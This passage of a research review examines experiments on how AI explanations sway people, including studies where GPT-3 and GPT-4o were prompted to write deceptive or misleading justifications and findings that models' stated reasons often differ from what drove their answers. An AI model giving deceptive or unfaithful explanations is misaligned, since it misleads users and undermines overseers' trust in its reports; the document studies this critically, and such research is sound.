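Students solved fewer puzzles when a right answer came with a misleading explanation (p < 0.001). The effect was large. A randomly chosen student's accuracy with good explanations would exceed another's with misleading ones about 79% of the time. So coherence alone did not persuade the students. They could check the stated reason against the words in the puzzle, which is much harder to do with a classifier's bars or photographs of unfamiliar birds.

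Cabitza and colleagues conclude that students had not noticed the misleading explanations, because the students were about equally confident in both cases. Equal confidence doesn't quite show this. A student who noticed nothing could have accepted the AI's answer, which was right. But a student could also have seen that the words were flowers, decided that the AI had made a mistake, and chosen another answer just as confidently. The false reason could also have confused students without their knowing it. Asking students whether they agreed with each explanation would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

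The good and misleading explanations also belonged to different puzzles, which may account for part of the difference. Cabitza and colleagues report that the puzzles with misleading explanations were easier, which would make their estimate too low. A safer design would give each puzzle a good explanation in one group of students and a misleading one in another. It would also include right answers without explanations, to show whether a misleading explanation is worse than none.

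The weaker students suffered more, which resembles the result for non-expert birdwatchers, but this is poor evidence that less able people are more vulnerable. The researchers defined weak and strong students by their accuracy in the experiment itself, so a student who happened to be misled often would land in the bottom group. They also compared only the top and bottom quarters, which had five or six people each.

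### Explanations that reveal a biased model

The largest of these experiments tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that an AI is biased (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*). Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

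According to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2023), diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with a standard model and its explanations than without any AI. When the model's predictions were systematically biased, accuracy was 11.3 points lower than without AI, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanations that showed the biased models were relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit from this warning, a clinician had to see which part of the image the AI was using, realise that it had no bearing on the diagnosis, and then trust the prediction less. The results do not show which of these steps failed, but they show that people can be misled by a model even when an explanation reveals its bad reasoning.

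In this experiment, biased explanations always accompanied biased advice, so it cannot show how a bad explanation affects people's response to good advice in medicine. It is much better evidence than the bird experiment on whether explanations protect people from bad advice, because it had hundreds of professionals and a control group that saw the same kind of predictions without explanations. However, the cases were written descriptions, and clinicians with a real patient could examine the person or order more tests.

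Explanations may not add much to good medical advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5% of the time. This rose to 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the AI. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. If explanations usually help this little, even occasional harm from wrong ones could outweigh the benefit.

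Researchers would have to keep the advice the same and change only the explanation to isolate that harm. The insulin study *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* includes a small test of this kind. For ten cases, its researchers shuffled the contributions among a patient's features, so the numbers no longer matched the features beside them. Clinicians chose a dose alone, then with the AI's dose, and finally with the AI's dose and the shuffled explanation, without knowing that it was faulty. Because every clinician followed the same order, the final dose may also reflect extra time to think. A larger trial could avoid this by randomly assigning clinicians to genuine explanations, shuffled ones or none.

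## What do people learn from a wrong explanation of a right answer?

A wrong explanation may do harm that nobody notices at the time. If an AI system correctly calls a building Art Nouveau but gives a false reason, someone who accepts the answer gets this building right but may then misjudge the next one without the AI's help. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested whether this happens. The team, which included three researchers from the bird experiment, collected the data in August 2024 and first published the results in a preprint of the same title (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024).

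The 160 participants, recruited in the United States through Prolific, sorted photographs of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian architecture. They first read a short description of each style. Art Nouveau has curving, asymmetrical lines inspired by nature, Art Deco has angular lines that point upwards, and Georgian buildings have symmetrical fronts with fanlights above the doors. Participants were split into four groups of 40. One group had no AI, one saw only the AI's answer, one saw the answer with a right explanation, and one saw the answer with a wrong explanation. Everyone classified six buildings alone, then twelve with whatever support their group received, and then six new ones alone.

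The answers and explanations came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the researchers made sure that every answer was right. To get wrong explanations, they told the model to classify the building and then justify the answer misleadingly, using features visible in the picture. In an invented example, the model calls a house Georgian because of its strong vertical lines, which are really a mark of Art Deco. The photograph alone would not expose the mistake, because the lines are there, but participants could reopen the style descriptions at any time while they had support.

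| Share of buildings classified correctly | Before | With support | Afterwards, alone | Change from before to afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points |
| Advice only | 51.7% | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points |
| Advice with right explanations | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points |
| Advice with wrong explanations | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points |

Since the AI's advice was always right, every mistake people made with its help was a case of underreliance. They made more of these mistakes when the explanation was wrong than when it was right (corrected p = 0.021). Similarly, non-experts in the bird experiment rejected right advice when the photographs didn't fit it.

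### The claim of a misinformation effect

Spitzer and colleagues say that wrong explanations produced a "misinformation effect". Memory researchers use this term when misleading information received after an event changes what people remember of it. In a 1974 experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, people watched a film of a car accident and then estimated the cars' speed. Some read a question about how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and others read the same question with the word "hit". A week later, people who had read "smashed into" were more likely to remember broken glass, although the film showed none.

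In the building experiment, the wrong explanation corresponds to the misleading question. Spitzer and colleagues tested how it affected two things people might learn from working with the AI. The first is procedural knowledge, the ability to do the task, which they measured by accuracy without help. The second is reasoning, the ability to say what distinguishes the styles, which they measured with written answers.

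The test for a misinformation effect is whether people who saw wrong explanations did worse than people who saw only the AI's right answers.

### Did wrong explanations reduce accuracy?

People who had seen wrong explanations scored 63.3% on the final buildings, and people who had seen only the answers scored 65.4%. The difference is five correct answers out of 240 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.356). The published test statistic implies a 95% interval from about 13 points worse to 9 points better with wrong explanations, so the result doesn't show that they are harmless. With scores this variable, a study would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference.

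The gap between wrong and right explanations was larger, at 9.2 points. A one-sided test, which looks only for harm from wrong explanations, gives p = 0.043. But the researchers ran several such tests, which made it more likely that at least one would look significant by chance. To account for this, they used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, and reported a corrected value of 0.085. That is about twice 0.043, which would be the correction for two tests, but the preprint's appendix lists three comparisons. Correcting for all three would give about 0.13.

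The two groups also differed before anyone had seen an explanation. The group that went on to see right explanations classified 16 more of its 240 buildings correctly than the other group in the first test, and 22 more (9.2 percentage points) in the last. Subtracting the first gap from the last, a method called difference-in-differences, leaves an advantage of six buildings, or 2.5 points. This probably subtracts too much. A score on six buildings is a noisy measure of someone's ability, so part of the early gap was luck that would have disappeared by the last test anyway. A reasonable estimate of the benefit of right over wrong explanations is between 2.5 and 9.2 points, but the experiment cannot rule out that there was no benefit.

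The two versions of the paper report the same accuracy figures but draw different conclusions. The preprint finds support for the hypothesis that wrong explanations lead to lower procedural knowledge. The journal version finds no evidence for it, although its abstract still describes procedural knowledge as impaired.

People who had seen wrong explanations scored 12 points higher on the final buildings than people who had no AI, although they had started slightly lower. This goes clearly against the idea that wrong explanations leave people worse off than no help. The paper's p-value of 0.986 comes from a one-sided test for harm, so a value this close to one means that the difference lies in the other direction. A two-sided test would give p ≈ 0.03 in favour of the group with wrong explanations. Comparing the groups' improvements instead gives slightly weaker evidence (p = 0.061).

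Spitzer and colleagues also point to the fall in accuracy when the support ended, which was largest for people with wrong explanations. But their fall of 22.7 points was barely larger than the 22.5 points for people who had seen only the answers. With right explanations, the fall was 20.0 points. These falls are weak evidence of forgetting, because someone could score 100% with support by copying the AI and learning nothing. Accuracy fell by 9.6 points even in the group without AI, which had no support to lose, perhaps because the last set of buildings was harder or people were getting tired.

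### Right answers for wrong reasons

The written answers provide better evidence for a misinformation effect. At the end, participants described each style in their own words. A language model scored each description against the one they had read at the start, from 0 (completely incorrect or irrelevant) to 5 (completely correct and comprehensive). The researchers averaged the three scores and converted them to percentages.

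| | Score for written reasoning |
|---|---|
| No AI | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 62.4% |
| Advice with right explanations | 60.0% |
| Advice with wrong explanations | 54.6% |

People who had seen wrong explanations scored lower than people who had seen only the answers (corrected p = 0.046). Testing for a misinformation effect requires this comparison, and the result is in the predicted direction. A language model served as the judge, which is less of a concern because the researchers compared its scores with those of two human coders for the journal version and found good agreement (0.755, where 1 would be perfect).

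It is unclear whether the scores measure what people learned from the explanations. If they did, right explanations should have raised the score above that of advice alone, but the score was slightly lower. The advice-only group may have happened to contain good writers or people with good memories, which would exaggerate the one significant difference. After correction, scores with wrong explanations did not differ significantly from scores with right explanations (p = 0.104) or with no AI (p = 0.241). Participants also wrote their descriptions only once, so the data do not show that wrong explanations decreased their reasoning ability, although the paper says they did.

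The score may partly reflect how well people remembered the opening text. The preprint includes four participants' answers, and the best one, with a score of 4.33, repeats many details from that text, including the stucco and terracotta of Art Deco and the fanlights of Georgian doors. Someone who learned to recognise the styles by eye but forgot these details would get a low score.

Loftus and Palmer showed that people remembered a particular thing that had never been there. An equivalent test here would count how often people described a style as having a feature that a wrong explanation had attributed to it, such as strong vertical lines for Georgian houses. The scores do not separate such errors from vague or incomplete answers, but the journal article's supplementary materials contain the participants' answers, so other researchers could attempt this count.

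Spitzer and colleagues describe the group given wrong explanations as making right decisions for wrong reasons, and compare this to the "Clever Hans effect". Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from people nearby. AI researchers use the name for models that reach right answers through irrelevant features of the data. The comparison is plausible for people, since they can learn to recognise an architectural style from examples while holding a false belief about what defines it. But the group's averages don't show that the people who gave false reasons were the same people who classified the buildings correctly.

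The experiment was also not a good test of the harm a false reason can do. The researchers had picked photographs that clearly showed the features of each style. Someone who believes that vertical lines make a house Georgian can still recognize a typical Georgian house by its symmetry and fanlight. But this person might mistake a tall Art Deco building with few other distinguishing features for a Georgian one. A test that included buildings like this could distinguish people who had learned the style from those who had learned a wrong rule that usually works.

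### Learning from the answers alone

The twelve right answers probably account for most of what people learned in this experiment. Someone who sees four correctly labelled photographs of each style can start to notice what they have in common. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) found the same kind of learning in cancer diagnosis. Novices practised on scans with an AI system that showed only where a nodule was and the probability that it was malignant. On later cases, without help, they did better than novices who had practised without AI. The benefit was smaller than in another study in which the AI also showed the diagnostic features. The paper compares these novices to a machine-learning algorithm that learns from labelled data.

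This may also explain why having had the AI helped people here but hurt them in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Most people have learned fractions at school, so when they let an AI solve fraction problems, they miss practice in a skill they already have. But few people can tell Art Deco from Georgian architecture, and those who worked without the AI had only the short descriptions to learn from.

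The right answers may even have kept people from learning the false reasons given with them. If the wrong explanations linked vertical lines to Georgian houses in one case and to Art Nouveau in another, participants had no consistent false rule to learn and could have ignored the explanations. They rated the task as more demanding with wrong explanations than with right ones (33.6% compared with 28.3% on a task-load scale), which may mean that some of them noticed that the reasons didn't make sense. Their trust in the AI was nearly the same, at 47.1% and 48.8%.

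### Which errors do the damage?

Experiments with mathematics lessons suggest that the kind of error matters. In *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), people practised school-level problems with help and then solved similar problems alone. In the first experiment, with about 1,200 participants, people who saw a language model's explanation learned more than people who saw only the correct answer. The second experiment added wrong explanations, some with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People who saw these learned more than people who saw only the correct answer, but less than people who saw a correct explanation.

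A wrong explanation can be better than a correct answer alone. In the first experiment, Kumar and colleagues found that people improved because they adopted the strategies they were shown. A solution with a multiplication error can still demonstrate a sound strategy that the learner can use. The false reasons in the building experiment attached the wrong features to each style, so they contained nothing sound to learn. The two experiments make it likely that people learn more from right explanations than from wrong ones, but how much less they learn from a wrong one depends on whether the error affects the part they will use again.

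Both experiments leave open what happens when a system is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, as real systems are. In *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025), 252 learners worked on twelve mathematics problems and received feedback that was always right, wrong half of the time or always wrong, or received no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved significantly more than those who got none, as did those whose feedback was always right. The paper reports no significant improvement for the group whose feedback was wrong half of the time.

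The researchers suggest that people who got only wrong feedback noticed the errors and thought harder about the problems. They did spend more time on them and report more confusion than people who got no feedback. Mixing good and wrong feedback could be worse if the good feedback makes people less suspicious of the wrong feedback. However, each group had only about 63 people, so the difference between the mixed group and the others could be due to chance. The tests before and after the lesson also used identical questions, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new problems.

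People new to a subject often miss errors. Tiffany Li and colleagues built a chatbot for learning introductory statistics and planted factual errors in some of its answers. The 177 participants could check a textbook or search the web, and earned a small bonus for reporting errors. According to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), they had about a 15% chance of reporting one. Their accuracy on practice problems was 25–30% when they met errors, compared with 60–66% for people whose chatbot made none. Some said they saw no need to check an answer that didn't conflict with what they knew, but beginners know too little to catch many errors that way.

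This loss is much larger than the one in the building experiment, probably because the chatbot's errors concerned facts that people needed to solve the problems. The participants judging buildings were always shown the right answer, whatever explanation came with it. Li's figures measure performance during practice, so they don't show how much of the loss would remain in a later test.

### Corrections and delays

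A warning might make people check explanations more carefully. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, told some of 252 Japanese pupils that the fox character guiding them through a mathematics program could make mistakes. The others saw only a reminder to read its messages carefully. The warned pupils asked for more hints, 1.09 per step compared with 0.75, but made about as many errors as the others. The fox's hints were always right, and class cancellations kept many pupils from taking the final test, so the study cannot show whether a warning stops people from learning something false.

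Correcting a wrong explanation afterwards may not undo its effect. Spitzer and colleagues cite psychological research in which false information continued to influence people after it was corrected. Their own experiment did not test corrections and took only about 15 minutes. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* lasted four weeks but did not compare right explanations with wrong ones.

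Outside the laboratory, people could go on believing a false reason for a right answer for an unusually long time. A loan officer who follows wrong advice may eventually see the loan go bad. But an officer who approves a good loan for a false reason sees the borrower repay, and may take this as evidence that the reason was sound. Outcomes will reveal the mistake only when the false reason leads to a wrong answer in a later case.

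## How do explanations written by language models shift judgement?

A SHAP explanation is calculated, and has only one correct result for a given model, case and set of reference data. A language model instead explains its own answer by writing more text that fits the question and the answer, usually an argument that the answer is right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, point out that such text gives reasons why an answer is correct, which may not be the reasons the model produced that answer. They think models explain themselves so readily because developers train them on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long responses.

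A language model can argue for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Kim and colleagues needed paragraphs supporting both answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. In separate chats, they asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, why "yes" was correct and why "no" was correct, and it gave an argument each time.

The reasons a model cites for its answer usually reflect only part of what drove it. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models in *Necessary or Sufficient?* by changing the factors in a case. A factor is necessary to the extent that changing it changes the answer, and sufficient to the extent that keeping it preserves the answer. They compared these scores with the order in which the models ranked the factors in their explanations, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and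 0 means no relationship. The average correlation was about 0.35 for both scores in a recommendation task. In a task that involved monitoring prompts, it was 0.43 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency.

Users often assume that a language model's explanation matches how it reached its answer more closely than it does. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT, and nine of them believed its responses at least partly explained how it had reached its answers. Step-by-step solutions and links to sources encouraged this belief. Several participants who knew a lot about language models rejected it.

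### Arguments for false headlines

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of model-written explanations that support false claims. They gave GPT-3 news headlines and had it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because..." or "This is FALSE because...". Filtering left 28 headlines, each with an honest explanation and a deceptive one, which presented a true headline as false or a false one as true.

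Participants rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw the AI's verdict on each, and could then revise their rating. Some saw only the verdict and others also saw an explanation. Everyone received a mixture of honest and deceptive verdicts. (The abstract reports 11,780 observations from 589 participants, or 20 each. The methods section gives about twice as many because it also counts ratings of trivia statements.)

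| Reported effect on belief, in points | False headline, AI says true | True headline, AI says false |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Added by the explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanations made the deception more effective in both directions, but adding them had less than half the effect of the verdict alone. The size of the effects on true headlines is uncertain. The regression includes interaction terms, so the figures in the last column may be differences from the effects on false headlines. If so, the verdict alone lowered belief in true headlines by about 1.0 point, and the explanation lowered it by a further 0.4.

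Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The limits of the rating scale could explain this difference, even if GPT-3 was no more persuasive when arguing for falsehoods. If someone rates a true headline 3.5 before seeing any feedback, an honest explanation can raise the rating by at most 1.5 points, while a deceptive one can lower it by up to 2.5. Deceptive explanations therefore had more room to change ratings if people's first guesses were right more often than not.

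Some of the deceptive explanations were logically invalid: the verdict would not follow even if everything in them were true. An invented example is "It is true that the city has banned cars, because many cities have traffic problems." People believed false headlines less when the argument for them was invalid than when it was valid (p = 0.02). For true headlines that the AI called false, validity made no clear difference (p = 0.13). Danry and colleagues suggest that people need a sound-looking argument to accept something false but can be persuaded more easily to stop believing something true. The experiment did not test that difference directly, so the evidence for it is weak.

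People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not noticeably more resistant to the deceptive explanations. People who said they knew a lot about a headline's topic were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. But they rated their own knowledge, so this may only show that overconfident people are easier to convince.

### Support for right and wrong answers alike

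Most systems aren't designed to deceive, but they also give arguments for their wrong answers. Kim and colleagues had 308 people each answer eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. GPT-4o generated Theta's text, and half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

| Participants gave the same answer as the AI | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
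|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| AI wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Without explanations, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with right answers by 11.0 percentage points and with wrong answers by 4.6. The increase for wrong answers is less certain. Based on the published coefficients, it is roughly 1.7 standard errors from zero, a little short of the usual threshold for significance.

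Explanations therefore raised overall accuracy in this experiment, from 44.5% to 47.7% without sources, even though the AI was wrong half the time. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, explanations would raise accuracy by about 9.4 points (0.9 × 11.0 − 0.1 × 4.6). Persuasive explanations improve accuracy on average if the AI is usually right, but they do little to help people notice when it is wrong.

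Explanations may also stop people from asking follow-up questions. Participants had a follow-up question 65.3% of the time when they saw only a wrong answer, but 27.6% of the time when the wrong answer came with an explanation. That is almost the same rate as for right answers with explanations.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found that explanations made people agree more with a language model's predictions but did not make their decisions more accurate. The 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. One group saw only GPT-4o's prediction for each case, while the other groups also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After every decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

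People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. Persuasive explanations had no additional effect, and extreme ones seemed to work less well, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups (p = 0.44). In an analysis that Marusich and colleagues had not planned in advance, much of the extra agreement came from cases where the AI was wrong. Twenty rounds of feedback did not teach people to be selective about when to follow the AI.

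Marusich and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, in which people who saw a language model's explanations tended to overestimate the model's accuracy.

### Contradictions as a warning sign

An AI's mistakes can be easier to catch from generated text than from a bar chart, because the text can contradict itself. According to the explanation for the wrong answer about Brazil in Kim and colleagues' experiment, more than two-thirds of South Americans live there. But the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, make the share just under half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this, and none of the 12 for right answers did.

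When the explanation contradicted itself, people accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Some participants said they worked out the percentage themselves. But the researchers had not planted the contradictions, which occurred in three questions, and people may have found the wrong answers to those questions less plausible anyway. A better test would compare consistent and inconsistent explanations for the same wrong answer.

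Even if the contradictions caused the whole difference, about seven in ten people still gave the wrong answer with the evidence against it on the screen. Nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained no contradictions, so a reader who relied on contradictions alone to spot errors would have missed most of them.

### Do longer explanations persuade more?

*The explanation makes sense*, the 2026 study of political news, compared explanations of different lengths. Its 124 participants each read extracts from three articles and classified each article as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. They then saw GPT-4o's label and could change their answer. Half got a one-sentence explanation averaging about 25 words, and the other half got three bullet points averaging about 54 words in total. The reference label for each article was its publisher's usual political leaning.

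| Decisions changed, out of 186 in each group | Brief explanation | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| To the reference label | 5 | 14 |
| Away from the reference label | 5 | 14 |
| From one other label to another | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 14 (7.5%) | 37 (19.9%) |

Detailed explanations made people change their minds more often. Among people who first disagreed with GPT-4o, 42% switched to its label after a detailed explanation and 15% after a brief one. But the extra changes were as likely to move people away from the reference label as towards it, partly because GPT-4o's labels matched the reference only 49% of the time.

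Detailed explanations multiplied the odds of a changed decision by 3.1 compared with brief ones, but only 51 decisions changed in total, so the size of the effect is very uncertain (95% interval 1.4 to 6.9). The researchers generated the two kinds of explanation separately, and GPT-4o's label differed between them for 8 of the 60 articles. Leaving those articles out hardly changes the estimate (2.9), so the differing labels probably don't account for the effect. The longer explanations also gave more reasons, and the study can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the length. No group saw labels alone, so the study doesn't show whether a brief explanation is more persuasive than none.

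### Overruling the AI at work

Professionals often use AI advice to get through many cases quickly, and their main contribution is to catch its mistakes. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested whether written explanations help people catch these mistakes. In the study, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 early-stage innovations. One group worked without AI, another saw the AI's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and a third also saw a written rationale. The model was GPT-4, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard.

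Lane and colleagues report in their 2025 abstract that both groups with AI did better than the group without it. They found that the AI's rationales made people follow its recommendations more often but did not improve the quality of their decisions. The rationales may also, they write, have led people to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (Okoone, 2026), a technology company's summary of the research, reports that recommendations alone brought people's decisions closer to those of a panel of four experts, but adding a rationale removed this benefit. People who saw rationales were more willing to follow a recommendation to reject, so they turned down more proposals that the experts wanted to keep. They also made fewer "productive overrides", the researchers' term for checking and correcting a persuasive but mistaken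 recommendation.

Okoone reports that people agreed with the AI about 75% of the time whether or not they saw a rationale, compared with 54% for people working alone. If so, most of the increase in agreement came from the recommendation itself, as it did with the false headlines. The rationale mainly changed which recommendations people followed. In both accounts, people did no better with rationales than with bare recommendations, but the accounts differ on whether people with rationales did better than people working alone.

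Nobody knows yet which early-stage projects will succeed, so a "mistake" in this experiment means a disagreement with a panel of four experts. An evaluator who rejected a proposal the panel liked may turn out to have been right. Rejecting too much is a serious error when the aim is to find unusual ideas, but it may be the safer error in fraud detection.

### Showing the model's reasoning

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, though companies often show users only a summary of it. The reasoning helps the model reach its answer, so it might seem a better guide than an argument written afterwards.

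*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared these options. Participants with a high-school education judged whether the model DeepSeek R1 had correctly solved eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of its answers were wrong. Each group had 25 people, and most participants could not have solved the problems themselves.

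| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found the text helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |

The abstract says that reasoning text and arguments written afterwards make people accept more answers regardless of whether they are correct. The figures don't support this for reasoning text, which increased acceptance of right answers but not of wrong ones. The argument written afterwards did raise acceptance of wrong answers, by 3.8 points, but each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so chance could easily explain a difference of this size. (A fifth group, which saw arguments both for and against each answer, accepted the fewest wrong ones, at 46.9%.)

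The last column shows how often people said the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They gave the highest ratings to the arguments written afterwards, which came from a different model, DeepSeek V3, that had not helped solve the problems. People's feeling that they understood an answer was evidently a poor sign that they had seen where it came from, and it was also a poor sign that the answer was right. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers but judged only 55.8% correctly. When they did not find it helpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

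A larger experiment tested whether people who see a model's reasoning still use their own knowledge. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people decide which job candidates to hire with advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told them the AI did not have this rating. Participants always made a decision before they saw the AI's.

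One group saw no reasoning. A second saw an edited version of Gemini's reasoning that reached its recommendation in three different ways, and a third saw only the first of these.

| | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, both with the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, person with extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
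| Accuracy gained with the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All groups followed the AI less once they had a rating that the AI lacked, but the groups that saw its reasoning still followed it more than the others did. They also gained less accuracy from the extra rating. This may partly be because they were more accurate to begin with, since following the AI worked well for the first 20 candidates and they did so slightly more. Their higher agreement with the AI in the second row is more direct evidence that the reasoning drew people away from their own knowledge. An argument about education and experience can be sound and still lead to the wrong decision if it omits the most important fact.

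Long reasoning was no more persuasive than short reasoning here, unlike the detailed explanations of news articles. This is possibly because the three bullet points about an article gave readers new details, while the extra reasoning about a candidate reached the same conclusion from the same two ratings. Agreement was also already high, so longer reasoning had less room to increase it.

People who read a model's reasoning do not always judge it on its merits. In an experiment in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of reasoning that contained errors. Agreement with the model's final answer was the strongest predictor of their trust, and people who agreed more also detected fewer errors. It is unclear whether agreement caused them to miss errors, since missing an error also gives people more reason to agree with the answer.

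### Effects on later decisions

These experiments measured what people decided while they could see the explanation or immediately afterwards. Unlike the architecture experiment with GPT-4o's false reasons, none of them had people decide new cases later without the AI.

Generated explanations might have more lasting effects than bar charts because they make general claims about the world. Danry and colleagues give the example of an AI explanation that vaccine production is to blame for climate change because it gives off carbon monoxide. Someone who believes this could apply the supposed fact about manufacturing to other medicines. A later test could ask people who saw the explanation to judge new headlines that depend on the same false claim, and compare their answers with those of people who saw only the false verdict.

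The results are also a limited guide to current systems, because the models studied, which range from GPT-3 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, are all well behind the best models of late 2026. Marusich and colleagues gave their prompts to newer models and found the text similar enough that they don't expect very different results. But better models make fewer mistakes, and people who rarely see a mistake may check less carefully. Experiments in which half the answers are wrong, like those of Kim and of Palod, cannot show how people behave when mistakes are rare.

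## Can explanations teach people to decide better on their own?

After seeing the explanations, the investors distrusted competitive borrowers more, which was a poor rule even in the game where they learned it. Carry-over helps when people learn something new that also holds in later cases. A doctor who learns from an AI system what a malignant nodule looks like can use that knowledge when the system is unavailable, and can also notice when the system is wrong.

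People can make better decisions with an AI's help without learning from its explanations, because they can copy its answers. In the experiment on contrastive explanations by Buçinca and colleagues, two groups saw different explanations but did about equally well with the AI's help, getting 58% and 56% of their answers right. When they later worked alone, the first group got 39% right and the second 47%.

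### An explanation without an answer

People often learn things without trying to while doing something else, which psychologists call incidental learning. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether this happens when people get advice from an AI. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three questions about different meals: one before any help, one with help and one afterwards.

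The help came from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant. Gajos and Mamykina told participants that it sometimes made mistakes, but it was always right. They tried three designs in separate experiments with 251, 268 and 221 people. For some facts, participants answered without the AI and then got feedback. The feedback was either just "right" or "wrong", or that verdict plus the fact.

The table shows gains as a share of the possible improvement. Someone who goes from 50% to 75% has a gain of (75 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.5.

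| What the AI showed | Gain with the AI's help | Gain afterwards | Gain afterwards from a bare verdict | Gain afterwards from a verdict and the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation together | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Answer and explanation, after the person had answered | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three designs improved people's immediate decisions, but only the explanation without an answer taught them more than an answer alone did. This result held when Gajos and Mamykina repeated the third experiment with new participants.

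A likely reason is that someone told only that "avocados are a significant source of fat" still has to find the avocado, compare the two meals and draw the conclusion, and the later question requires the same steps. People can skip these steps when the answer is already on the screen. Gajos and Mamykina took the idea from research on navigation aids. In a study by Dey and colleagues, people found their way equally well with or without arrows showing them where to turn, but they learned more about the area without the arrows.

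In the second experiment, participants who had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's answer and the fact learned no more than they did from the AI's verdict alone. But people learned a lot when they answered first and then got the same fact as part of the feedback. With feedback, people knew for certain whether they had been right, while the AI's answer was only a suggestion that might be wrong. Gajos and Mamykina think that people may read feedback on their own performance more carefully than optional advice, or may pay more attention to information from human experts.

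These comparisons have some weaknesses. No single experiment compared all three AI designs. Green arrows pointed to the explanation in the explanation-only design but to the recommended meal in the others, and this difference alone may have made people read the explanation more carefully. No group saw the AI's answers without explanations, so the first experiment can't show whether the explanation added anything to the answer. The study also took most people only a few minutes, and the final questions tested facts they had just read.

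### Contrasting the AI's choice with a likely human one

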